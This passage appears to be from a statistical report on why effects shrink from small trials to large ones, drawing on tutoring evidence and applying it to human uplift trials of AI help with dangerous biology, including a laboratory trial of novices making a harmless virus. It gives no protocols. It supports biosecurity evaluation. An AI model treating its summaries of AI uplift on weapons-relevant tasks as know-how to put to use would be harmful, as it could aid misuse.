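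The best evidence on large programmes comes from a randomized trial that the University of Chicago and the research organisation MDRC run with eight American school systems. Bhatt, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report*, analysed 16,435 pupils from the 2023–24 school year. One form of tutoring cost about $2,000 per pupil and usually had four pupils to a tutor. A cheaper form, at about $1,200, usually had larger groups and some time on educational software. Being offered the $2,000 form raised scores by 0.046 SD, and being offered the $1,200 form raised them by 0.065 SD. For pupils who attended at least one session, the estimates were 0.055 and 0.085 SD.

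K-12 Dive reported that tutored pupils in two of the same school systems, Chicago and Fulton County in Georgia, had earlier gained two-thirds of a school year in maths, in 2022–23. Chalkbeat pointed out that this figure left out the quarter of assigned pupils who never attended. Their exclusion cannot fully explain why the later results were smaller, because the later estimates for pupils who did attend were only one or two months of learning.

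Evaluations without random assignment have found similarly small effects. Kraft, Schueler and Falken describe a study of eight American districts that tutored more than 12,000 pupils in 2022–23. It estimated effects of 0.03 SD in maths and 0.07 SD in reading, neither clearly different from zero. Britain's National Tutoring Programme raised scores in school years 3 to 6 by 0.06 SD in maths and 0.03 SD in English, and made no difference in years 10 and 11. The Australian state of Victoria found no significant effect from its programme. These studies compared tutored pupils with others who had similar earlier scores. If schools picked pupils who were falling behind in ways the earlier scores did not show, the estimates are too low.

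Programmes other than tutoring have also struggled to repeat early successes as they grew. Of 67 American programmes that received federal money to expand after promising early results, only 12 (18%) worked when they were larger. Some of the other 55 may have had small benefits that their evaluations were too imprecise to detect, a common problem among the large trials that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis reviewed. Even so, the low success rate shows that promising early results can be a weak guide to how well a programme works once it expands.

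### One trial, four effect sizes

A reported effect can halve without any change in the teaching. Cook and colleagues tested the daily maths tutoring that Kraft compared with free school breakfasts. The tutoring has three published effect sizes, which differ in which pupils they include and which group's spread of scores they use as the unit. Being offered tutoring had a smaller effect than receiving it because the offer raised the share of pupils with a tutor by only about 57 percentage points.

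These three effect sizes imply that the national standard deviation is about a fifth larger than the trial's, so the effect of the offer is about 0.11 SD on the national scale.

| | Control group's standard deviation | National standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who received tutoring | 0.23 SD | 0.19 SD |
| All pupils offered tutoring | 0.13 SD | about 0.11 SD |

All four numbers are correct, but they measure different things, so comparing numbers from different cells can be misleading. If a pilot reports 0.23 SD for the pupils it tutored, and the expanded programme reports 0.11 SD for everyone offered a place, the effect appears to have halved even if the tutoring worked as well as before.

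### Inflation that comes from measurement

Tests that researchers write themselves are the best-documented source of inflation. In the 1982 meta-analysis, tutoring raised scores by 0.84 SD on narrow tests written for the study and by 0.27 SD on broad standardized tests. Kraft found a smaller gap across education programmes of all kinds, with effects about twice as large on narrow tests. In the 265 tutoring trials, effects were 0.22 SD larger on researchers' own tests than on standardized tests, after adjustment for other features of the trials. Pupils who do well on a narrow test have learned something, but their gain on it is not a measure of how much they improved in reading or maths generally.

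The type of test explains only part of why larger programmes show smaller effects. Restricting the data to American trials with standardized tests lowers the average effect for the smallest programmes from 0.55 to 0.44 SD and barely changes the average for the largest. This removes about 30% of the gap between them.

Testing pupils soon after teaching also inflates effects. Anania and Burke's pupils took the final test at the end of the three weeks, while the material was fresh. The 2 SD effect therefore measures short-term learning, not how much the pupils still knew a term later.

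A standardized effect is also larger when the pupils in a trial have similar scores, because the gain is divided by a smaller standard deviation. Of the trials that Kraft, Schueler and Falken collected, 89% tested programmes aimed at low-performing pupils, whose scores vary less than those of pupils in general. If a programme takes only the bottom quarter of pupils on a test that correlates 0.8 with the final one, and scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of the group's final scores is about 72% of the national figure. A gain worth 0.20 SD on the national scale then becomes 0.28 SD in the trial's report. Small programmes can often choose their pupils more precisely than large ones, and when they do, this inflates their effects more.

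The measured effect also depends on the control group. In Bloom's experiments, tutoring raised scores by 2 SD compared with ordinary lessons, but by only about 0.9 SD compared with mastery learning. In Nashville, tutoring often took place during a school period set aside for individual work. Pupils without a tutor spent that time in small groups with a teacher or using adaptive software, which adjusts its exercises to each user. Earlier trials had generally compared tutoring with whole-class lessons alone. A small effect against a strong control means that tutoring added little to what the school would have provided anyway, even if pupils learned a lot from it. A district deciding whether to pay for tutoring needs to know how much it adds. The control group doesn't fully explain Nashville's modest average gains, because many pupils were tutored before or after school, on top of the individual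 work.

Tutored pupils may also raise the control group's scores by helping their classmates, for instance by disrupting lessons less. Kraft, Schueler and Falken doubt that this explains much of the decline, since a larger programme may cover more schools without tutoring a larger share of each class. They found mixed evidence on whether unpublished failures inflate the averages. Trials in peer-reviewed journals averaged effects of 0.45 SD, compared with 0.22 SD for other trials, but statistical checks showed little sign of missing results.

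### What programmes lose as they grow

Pupils in large programmes usually get less tutoring. Bhatt and colleagues estimate that pupils who attended received about 17 hours over the year in the more expensive form and about 13 in the cheaper one. Pupils received between 34 and 82 hours in earlier trials of Saga Education, the organisation whose tutoring methods the eight school systems had adapted. Saga's more expensive form had raised maths scores by 0.16 to 0.37 SD. Nashville delivered 125,000 hours to its 6,800 pupils, or about 18 hours each.

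The most extreme shortfall was in two programmes that Stanford researchers studied in a large city district. Schwartz (2025), in *Why Hasn't Tutoring Been More Effective?*, reports that pupils completed about 30% of the recommended sessions in reading and 36% in maths, and that neither programme raised scores overall. Tutoring could not start until November because the schools had to finish initial assessments. Almost half of the maths group never met a tutor, because administrators had not told classroom teachers which pupils should take part. Scores did improve in schools where pupils got at least half of their maths sessions, but those schools may also have been better run in other ways, so the extra sessions may not have caused the improvement.

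Bhatt and colleagues conclude that pupils learned about as much per minute of tutoring as in the Saga trials, and that more minutes would therefore bring larger gains. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because school systems chose how much tutoring to schedule, and those that scheduled more may have differed in other ways. Pupils offered the cheaper form of tutoring also received fewer hours than those offered the more expensive form, yet the estimated effect was no smaller. Across the 265 trials, programmes with more than 60 hours had the smallest effects, perhaps because schools give the most tutoring to pupils with the greatest difficulties. Four trials provide better evidence because they randomly assigned pupils to different amounts of tutoring, and in most of those comparisons more tutoring produced larger gains. It seems safe to say that pupils learned less because of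 the missing hours, but not that doubling the hours would double the effect.

Large programmes differ in design as well. In the meta-analysis, 49% of the smallest programmes gave each pupil a personal tutor, compared with 38% of the largest. When Kraft, Schueler and Falken adjusted for every feature they had recorded, including the type of test and the age of the pupils, the relationship between programme size and effect weakened by only about 30%.

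Changes in who takes part could explain some of the remainder. Compared with larger programmes, small ones had a higher share of pupils who were still learning English (by 13 percentage points), received special education (11 points) or came from poor families (8 points). If such pupils benefit most from tutoring, the average effect falls as a programme reaches others, even though no pupil learns less than before. The district would still get less learning from each additional place.

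Whether weaker pupils benefit most seems to depend on what the tutors teach. In Nashville, pupils in the middle of the district's range gained up to 0.22 SD in reading and 0.11 SD in maths, while those at the bottom and the top gained nothing on tests. Tutors there taught grade-level material, and Kraft suspects that pupils who were years behind could not yet follow it. The Stanford reading programme started every child with the most basic work on the sounds in words, and the weaker pupils made some progress while the stronger ones made none. A small programme can adjust its lessons to its pupils more easily than a district that has to write one set of materials for everybody.

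Delivery quality is the hardest cause to measure because most trials do not record it, but accounts from Nashville suggest how it suffers. The district began with college students who tutored online. Sessions lost time to software faults and missing headphones, and some children had to work in the hallway. The schools replaced their maths curriculum partway through, so staff had to write new guides for tutors. The district eventually switched to its own teachers, who knew the pupils and could teach in person. There were too few teachers to tutor each child individually, so they took three or four pupils at a time. About half the pupils had their sessions before or after school. In the meta-analysis, tutoring outside school hours had effects 0.19 SD lower than tutoring during the school day, other recorded features being equal.

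Programmes that kept to a demanding design lost less of their effect as they grew. Kraft, Schueler and Falken separately analysed programmes that tutored in person at school, during school hours, with no more than three pupils per tutor, a set curriculum, at least three sessions a week and at least 15 hours in total. Compared with programmes of fewer than 100 pupils, the average effect in programmes of 100 to 399 was 18% smaller with this design and 42% smaller across all the trials. In programmes of 400 to 999 pupils, it was 44% smaller with this design and 54% smaller across all the trials. Only one programme with 1,000 pupils or more had all these features, so nobody yet knows whether the design would preserve the effect across a whole district.

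## How do small trials mislead about the size of an effect?

Some of the drop in measured effect from small trials to large programmes would happen even if the programmes kept their full effect as they grew. Estimates from small trials scatter widely around the truth, and the ones that attract attention are mostly those that were too high by chance. The scatter also makes researchers miss real effects in small trials, which is the more dangerous error in safety work.

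### Why significant results are too large on average

Suppose access to an AI model truly raises scores by 0.1 SD, and researchers test it on 100 people per group. The standard error, which measures how far a trial's estimate typically falls from the true effect, depends on the size of the groups:

standard error ≈ √(2 ÷ people per group)

With 100 people per group, the standard error is √0.02, or 0.14 SD. If 1,000 teams run this trial without mistakes, about two-thirds will get an estimate between −0.04 and 0.24 SD, and the average of the estimates will be about 0.1 SD, the true effect. Statisticians call a method unbiased when its estimates are right on average.

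An estimate is statistically significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 0.28 SD. A team whose estimate is right, at 0.1 SD, will report no significant effect. A team will get a significant result only by luck, for example if the random draw puts more of the able volunteers in the AI group. About 105 of the 1,000 teams will get an estimate above 0.28 SD. Another 4 will get one below −0.28 SD and report that AI makes people worse. Power is therefore about 11%.

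The 105 significant positive estimates average 0.34 SD, which is 3.4 times the true effect of 0.1 SD. This multiple is called the exaggeration ratio. The 891 estimates that were not significant average 0.07 SD. The full set of estimates is right on average, but anyone who reads only the significant results will greatly overestimate the effect.

Larger groups reduce the problem. These figures all assume a true effect of 0.1 SD:

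| People per group | Smallest significant estimate | Power | Average significant positive estimate | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.55 SD | 6% | 0.67 SD | 6.7 |
| 100 | 0.28 SD | 11% | 0.34 SD | 3.4 |
| 400 | 0.14 SD | 29% | 0.18 SD | 1.8 |
| 1,570 | 0.07 SD | 80% | 0.11 SD | 1.1 |

A significant result from a small trial is weak evidence about the size of an effect, even though it can seem especially impressive because the effect showed up despite so much noise. If the true effect were 0.01 SD instead of 0.1, the significant positive estimates from groups of 100 would still average 0.33 SD.

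The example assumes that readers see only significant results. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, a simulation study of the same bias, cautions that journals also publish some non-significant findings, so the inflation is usually milder in practice.

The European Union's pesticide-safety panel warned in its 2017 *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings* that when studies are small, any threshold inflates the results that pass it, whether the threshold is for statistical significance or for the effect size itself. This applies to an alarm threshold in an uplift trial.

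Picking the best of several results also exaggerates the effect. In the 1980s, researchers tested a job-training programme called JOBSTART in 13 American cities. It made little difference in 12 of them, but in San Jose participants later earned about $6,500 a year more than their peers. According to MIT's *How to avoid a “winner’s curse” for social programs* (2024), the US Department of Labor then tried the programme in another 12 cities and could not repeat the result. If 13 sites have the same true effect, the highest estimate will on average be about 1.7 standard errors above it. An evaluator who tests a model on a dozen tasks and reports the most worrying result should expect similar inflation.

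### How much promising education trials exaggerate

The Education Endowment Foundation in England labels some programmes promising after a first trial and pays for a second, larger one. Sims, Anders, Inglis and Lortie-Forgues (2022), in *Quantifying “Promising Trials Bias” in Randomized Controlled Trials in Education*, estimated how much 22 of these first trials had exaggerated their effects. For each trial, they assumed a true effect and simulated many repetitions with the original standard error. They then compared the average of the statistically significant results with the assumed effect. The calculation did not use the trial's own estimate.

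The foundation has no fixed threshold, but second trials became much more common when a first trial's lowest P value was under 0.11, so the researchers used that. The assumed true effect mattered far more, and they tried three sources for it:

| Source of the assumed true effect | Average exaggeration ratio | Average chance that the true effect has the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier trials of similar programmes (available for 8 of the 22) | 1.52 | 1% |
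| Kraft's medians for the same subject and grade | 3.08 | 7% |
| Average results of US government trials in the same subject | 5.55 | 16% |

The researchers favour the last row because the US government publishes its trials whatever the results. The 5.55 is less reliable than it looks because the ratio divides by the true effect, so it becomes very large when that effect is close to zero. Even by the lowest figure, promising trials overstated their effects by about half.

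These trials were not small by ordinary standards, but the standard error relative to the effect is what counts. In *Experimental education research*, Sims and colleagues report a median confidence interval 0.24 SD wide in trials from the English foundation and its American counterpart, so a typical estimate has to reach 0.12 SD, three times Kraft's weighted average, to be significant.

In a companion article, Adrian Simpson estimated the likely true effect of a programme from its trial result. The analysis covered 106 trials that the English foundation had published by March 2021. The foundation publishes all its trials, so missing failures could not skew the results. Simpson worked out how much of the variation between results was noise and treated the rest as real differences between programmes.

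On this estimate, a result that had only just reached significance was about 2.5 times the true effect, and there was a 16% chance that the true effect had the opposite sign. That chance is probably too high, because the model assumed that programmes do harm as often as good. Similar calculations gave a ratio of 1.7 for a set of psychology experiments and only 1.15 for late-stage medical trials, so the right correction depends heavily on the reference class.

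Simpson also estimated the power the trials actually had. Researchers had planned for a median of 83%, but the median estimate was 6%, barely above the 5% of trials that would reach significance if the programmes did nothing. Researchers had typically planned for an effect of 0.2 SD. In Simpson's model, only about 4% of true effects were larger than that.

Both analyses imply that when a programme is expanded because of a significant result in a noisy trial, the next estimate of its effect will probably be lower, even if delivery is perfect. Education researchers usually blame disappointing results after expansion on poor delivery. The tutoring evidence shows that delivery does suffer, but it may not explain the whole drop.

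### Publication bias and the feedback loop

Publication bias arises when studies with significant or welcome results are more likely to be published. It applies the significance filter to a whole literature, and pooling the published studies does not remove it. *Neglect of publication bias compromises meta-analyses of educational research* (Ropovik, Adamkovic and Greger, 2021) gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it. A meta-analysis of 198 published effects found an average of 0.62 SD, but when 23 laboratories repeated the original experiment following a preregistered plan, they found 0.04 SD.

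In education, a synthesis of about 800 meta-analyses put the average effect at 0.40 SD, while the large trials that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis reviewed averaged 0.06 SD. Publication bias cannot explain the whole gap, because the large trials also used broader tests, but reviewers rarely try to measure how much it does explain. Ropovik and colleagues examined all 110 meta-analyses that two leading education journals published between 2016 and 2020. Twenty did not address publication bias, and 46 tested for it without calculating a correction. The other 44 calculated one, but only 4 based their conclusions on the corrected figure. Many reviewers took a negative test for bias as a sign that their literature was sound, although the typical analysis had only 15 effects, too few to detect any but severe bias.

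Replications suggest how large the inflation is in other fields. *Manipulating the Alpha Level Cannot Cure Significance Testing* (2018) reports that when one project repeated published psychology experiments, the average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.403 to 0.197. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find less than half the original effect.

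*A chain as strong as its strongest link* (Gelman, 2023), a commentary on the two education studies, describes how this inflation sustains itself. Researchers read the published estimates, expect effects of that size, and recruit just enough people to detect them. They believe they have 80% power when the true figure may be nearer 6%. Most of the resulting trials find nothing significant. The few that do find a significant effect overestimate it, and researchers then plan the next trials around those estimates. Careful researchers are at a disadvantage because their honest estimates look small beside the published ones.

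The distribution of P values in a field can show that its trials have too little power. If the trials had 80% power, about a quarter of them would produce P values below 0.0005. If most of the significant results are instead between 0.01 and 0.05, the trials almost certainly have much less power than their researchers claim.

A small pilot does not give a reliable effect size for planning a larger trial. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, imagine a pilot of a medical treatment with 100 patients per group, in which 94% of treated patients and 90% of the others survive. The estimated effect is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 4 points. If the true effect is 1 point, a team that plans its main trial around the pilot's estimate will recruit a sixteenth of the patients it needs, because the required number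 is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

Comparisons between subgroups need even more people. For example, an estimate of how much more AI helps novices than experts has about twice the standard error of the estimated overall effect. The AI trial guidelines therefore advise about four times as many participants, but this is enough only if the difference is as large as the overall effect. If it is half as large, the trial needs 16 times as many.

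### A small trial that finds nothing has not shown safety

In the worked example, the AI had a real effect, but 891 of 1,000 teams found no significant effect. In an uplift trial, that mistake could mean releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, whereas in a trial of a harmless teaching programme it would mean only a missed opportunity.

The number of people needed for 80% power depends on how the researchers measure the outcome. For a standardized effect and the usual 0.05 threshold:

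people per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ (standardized effect)²

For success rates p₀ without AI and p₁ with it:

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, where 1.96 is the significance threshold and 0.84 is the margin needed for an 80% chance of exceeding it, both in standard errors. The last column below uses the stricter threshold that the AI trial guidelines recommend for novel claims.

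| True effect | People per group, P < 0.05 | People per group, P < 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 2,660 |
| 0.2 SD | 390 | 670 |
| Success rises from 5% to 10% | 430 | 730 |
| Success rises from 5% to 20% | 72 | 123 |

These are the minimum sample sizes for trials that randomly assign individuals. If only 80% of the AI group uses the AI, the effect of offering it falls by a fifth and the number of participants required rises by more than half.

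A trial with 72 people per group has a good chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 20%, but it would miss a rise from 5% to 10% about four times in five. Many trials are smaller. Paskov and colleagues reported a median of 110 participants, and a trial of that size, split into two equal groups, has 80% power only for an effect of about 0.53 SD, or for a rise in success from 5% to about 23%.

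The confidence interval shows which effect sizes a null result has not ruled out. If 7 of 72 people succeed with AI and 4 of 72 succeed without it, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from roughly −4 to 13 percentage points. At the upper end, AI would have more than tripled the success rate.

Sims and colleagues describe a trial in England of Embedding Formative Assessment, a programme that trains teachers to check pupils' understanding during lessons and adjust their teaching. The estimated effect was 0.10 SD, at least as good as the typical programme's, but it was not statistically significant because the interval, from −0.01 to 0.21 SD, included zero.

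To show that an effect is small, evaluators need a different test, and the AI trial guidelines suggest considering equivalence testing. Researchers state beforehand the largest effect they would treat as negligible, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. For safety, only the upper limit matters. Suppose evaluators can tolerate a rise of up to 5 percentage points from a base of 5%. If the AI has no effect, they need about 300 people per group for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval lies below 5 points. If it adds 2 points, they need about 980 per group, because that effect is closer to the limit.

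Lakens and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, would apply the same thinking to positive results. They argue that exaggeration ratios are useful for teaching but poor for designing or interpreting studies, and that researchers should test whether an effect exceeds a minimum size that matters. They also recommend checking the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could reach significance (0.28 SD in the worked example). It can be calculated without guessing the true effect, but it doesn't show how far to discount a significant estimate, which requires some assumption about the true effect.

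### Should novel claims require P below 0.005?

The stricter significance threshold in the AI trial guidelines comes from a 2018 article by Benjamin and 71 co-authors. Their argument depends on how often researchers test ideas that are wrong. If only 100 of 1,100 ideas are right, tests with 80% power and a threshold of 0.05 will produce 80 true positives and 50 false ones, so 38% of the discoveries will be false. With a threshold of 0.005 and the same power, there will be 80 true positives and 5 false ones, so only 6% will be false. Keeping the power at 80% takes about 70% more participants.

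The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. They also recommend reporting exact P values and describing evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong. The concern about false early findings is reasonable, because researchers running AI trials can choose among many models, prompts and outcomes.

But a stricter significance threshold makes the estimates that pass it more exaggerated. In the worked example with 100 people per group, the smallest significant estimate rises from 0.28 to 0.40 SD. Power falls from 11% to 2%, and the exaggeration ratio rises from 3.4 to 4.5.

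For safety, the bigger problem with a stricter threshold is that it misses more dangerous models. Suppose evaluators run 100 trials, each on a different model, with 72 people per group. Half of the models raise the success rate from 5% to 20%, and the other half have no effect. With the 0.05 threshold, the evaluators catch about 40 of the 50 dangerous models and raise about one false alarm. With 0.005, they almost never raise a false alarm, but they catch only about 25 dangerous models. The stricter threshold therefore avoids about one false alarm but misses about 15 more dangerous models. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, it would still avoid only about seven false alarms for each additional dangerous model missed.

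Recruiting more people helps under either threshold. With 123 per group, the strict rule would miss 20% of the dangerous models, and the usual rule would miss fewer than 5%.

Lakens and 87 colleagues objected to the 2018 proposal partly because it would produce more false negatives. *The quest for an optimal alpha* (Miller and Ulrich, 2019) quantifies the trade-off between false negatives and false positives. It assigns a value to each correct or mistaken result and calculates which significance threshold (alpha) gives the best total from a fixed number of participants. For the values tried, 0.005 was better when fewer than about 10% of the tested effects were real, and 0.05 was better when more than about 40% were. In between, the better threshold depended mainly on the value assigned to a false positive. With an effect of 0.5 SD and one set of values, raising the share of real effects from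 10% to 15% reversed the choice.

Most evaluators would put the chance that a capable model helps novices at all above 10%, and missing a serious danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. Both are reasons for a looser significance threshold when deciding on safeguards, possibly looser than 0.05. One signatory of the reply to Benjamin and colleagues went further in *How to justify your alpha* (2018), arguing that researchers should justify their tolerance for false negatives as well as their significance threshold.

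The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Benjamin and colleagues meant their threshold for claims of discovery and explicitly not for policy action. An evaluator can call a result with P = 0.03 suggestive in a published paper and still tighten safeguards because of it. However, the estimate that triggered the action is probably too high. A second trial, reported regardless of its result, gives an estimate that isn't inflated by selecting for significant results.

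## What have trials of AI help with dangerous biology found?

AI has helped people much more with written biology tasks than with laboratory work. In two studies from February 2026 that used models from around mid-2025, novices with AI were more than three times as likely as those without it to answer hard biology questions correctly, but no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks in a laboratory. The laboratory result is only weak reassurance, because so few people in either group finished.

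### The first trials, in 2024

The earliest trials asked people to plan a biological attack on paper, and experts marked the results. In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial of 50 students and 50 biologists with doctorates. Some could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest only the internet. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant.

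RAND's study, from the same month, had a similar design but tested two models. Average scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, and again neither difference was significant. RAND's participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the results partly reflect the models' safeguards.

Meta described a third trial in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Teams of two had six hours to write a plan, with or without a Llama 3 model that could search hundreds of scientific papers. Meta found no significant uplift and judged that releasing the models carried a low risk.

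A year later, few companies were testing their current models this way. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and listed a human trial only for Anthropic. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

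Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks. Three of these, the "core" tasks, stand in for the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

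Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, and then the researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. The control group could use search engines, videos and online textbooks, but a firewall blocked AI tools. The AI group could use the same resources plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters. Participants received no instructions for the tasks, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

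The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the control group did so.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio | Standardized effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | −0.14 SD |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.32 SD |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 | −0.11 SD |
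| Virus production (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 | 0.28 SD |
| Micropipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 | 0.14 SD |
| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 | 0.27 SD |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in cell culture, at about 14 percentage points (95% interval roughly −2 to 28). Hong and colleagues report a P value of 0.059 for it from a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.1.

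The analysis counted 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures, unless they had already succeeded. Among the 128 who attended nearly all sessions, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the controls succeeded at cell culture (P = 0.025). The P value makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because removing people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, and cell culture was one of several outcomes.

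AI seems to have helped people get further even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one, the last step of molecular cloning. (The figure in Active Site's own summary is 16 of 17 steps.) The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

### What the interval rules out

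For the main outcome, the risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The interval for the difference in completion rates was about −10 to 7 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because only nine people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters also expected a much larger effect than the trial found. With the control group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17% and a 36% chance of detecting a rise to about 12%.

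Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participants' ability. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model and its prior are sound, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that interval. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the core sequence, the estimated ratio is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

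The best single estimate is that mid-2025 models made the average novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on tasks like these. A doubling and a small negative effect are both well inside the interval, but a tripling is unlikely.

The estimate also comes from a statistical model that the researchers chose after seeing the data. They compared several and kept the one that predicted best, although the others gave similar pooled results. Five tasks are also a weak basis for predicting the effect on a "typical" task.

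The interval is for the average effect across novices, so it does not rule out a large effect on a few of them. In the cell-culture results, Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI helped participants more if they had more prior experience of biology or AI, or scored higher on a reasoning test, but the trial had far too few participants to compare subgroups reliably. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and its results are not direct evidence about later models.

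### The Los Alamos pilot

The pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, had only ten participants, all employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had about three days to make bacteria produce a human protein. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it.

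That is a difference of 40 percentage points, with an interval from about −16 to 73. If AI had made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, random assignment would have put at least three of those four in the AI group about a quarter of the time.

The result after a second attempt is unclear. The paper reports that four of five participants succeeded with AI and three of five without, but it describes only one control succeeding on the second attempt, which would bring the control total to two, not three. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. The pilot showed that such a trial is feasible but gave almost no information about the size of the effect.

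### Novices on written and coding tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems solved at a computer. Ten without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had a technical background and could program. The researchers randomly assigned them to do a long coding or design task, usually one each, either with several AI models or with the internet alone. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

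In the paper, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.6 (95% interval roughly 2.4 to 5.3, if the 5% is exact). On the SD scale, the effect is 0.79 (0.53 to 1.06). The paper's headline claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) is wrong because 4.16 is an odds ratio. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, repeats the mistake, giving "4.16 times more accurate" as if it were a ratio of success rates.

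Results varied between the sets of problems. On questions about practical virology, novices averaged 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without, while experts who used the internet but no AI averaged 0.222. Novices with AI beat such experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. Just ten people answered most of the written questions, so these scores depend heavily on who those ten were.

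AI made no clear difference on one set, a long virology design task, where participants averaged 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the published paper that the task was based on. They suspect this removed most of AI's benefit, because nobody needed help finding the relevant knowledge. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, which makes the comparison less reliable.

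### Why the effect shrinks in the laboratory

The two studies from February 2026 used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both tested novices and gave the control group internet access without AI. They differ most clearly in how far removed the outcome the researchers measured was from what an AI model supplies, which is mostly text.

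When a trial measures written answers, participants can hand in what the model wrote. Zhang and colleagues found signs that many did, and on most sets of problems the best model working alone scored higher than novices using AI. On a set of general laboratory-biology questions, for example, models alone averaged 0.605 and assisted novices 0.422. Such a trial comes close to testing the model itself. In a laboratory, the novice has to turn the text into physical work, and each step can fail for reasons that better text would not fix.

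AI's effect in percentage points can be smaller for finished projects than for an early step, which makes it harder to detect. In an invented example, a project needs a correct plan and then skilled bench work. AI raises the share of people with a correct plan from 10% to 40% but doesn't help with the bench work, at which 20% of those with a correct plan succeed. The share who finish the project therefore rises from 2% to 8%. The risk ratio is 4 for both outcomes, but the difference is 30 percentage points for plans and 6 for finished projects. For 80% power, a trial needs about 29 people per group to detect the effect on plans and about 200 per group to detect the effect on finished projects.

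Dilution of this kind makes an effect harder to detect but doesn't change the ratio. The ratio in the Active Site trial looks smaller, so dilution can't be the whole explanation. One likely reason is that the control group had other ways to learn. They had eight weeks, unlimited attempts and instructional videos, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

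Another reason is that the models often gave wrong answers in molecular cloning, where participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and reagents. The AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner than the controls, but asked for the correct ones at a similar rate. Skill with AI may matter too, though people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture.

The size of the gap depends on the unit. Because 77.6% of the controls succeeded at micropipetting, the risk ratio for that task could not have exceeded 1.29, a ceiling that the SD scale avoids. The five laboratory tasks average 0.18 SD, compared with 0.79 SD for the computer-based problems. The laboratory figure is a simple average of imprecise estimates, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Education shows a gap in the same direction, with larger effects on tests close to what a programme taught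 than on broad tests.

### Biologists with newer models

People with some university training in biology also matter for safety. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they may gain more from AI than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. OpenAI's trial in 2024 found a larger gain for biologists than for students, but neither gain was distinguishable from zero.

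Anthropic has since run a series of trials with biologists who have doctorates but no background in weapons or defence. They write a laboratory protocol for recovering a difficult virus, and graders score it and count how many of 18 possible "critical failures" it contains, errors that would each make the protocol fail. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic gives an average score of 0.668 with the model, 1.97 times the control group's. That was just under the doubling the company had chosen in advance as a warning sign.

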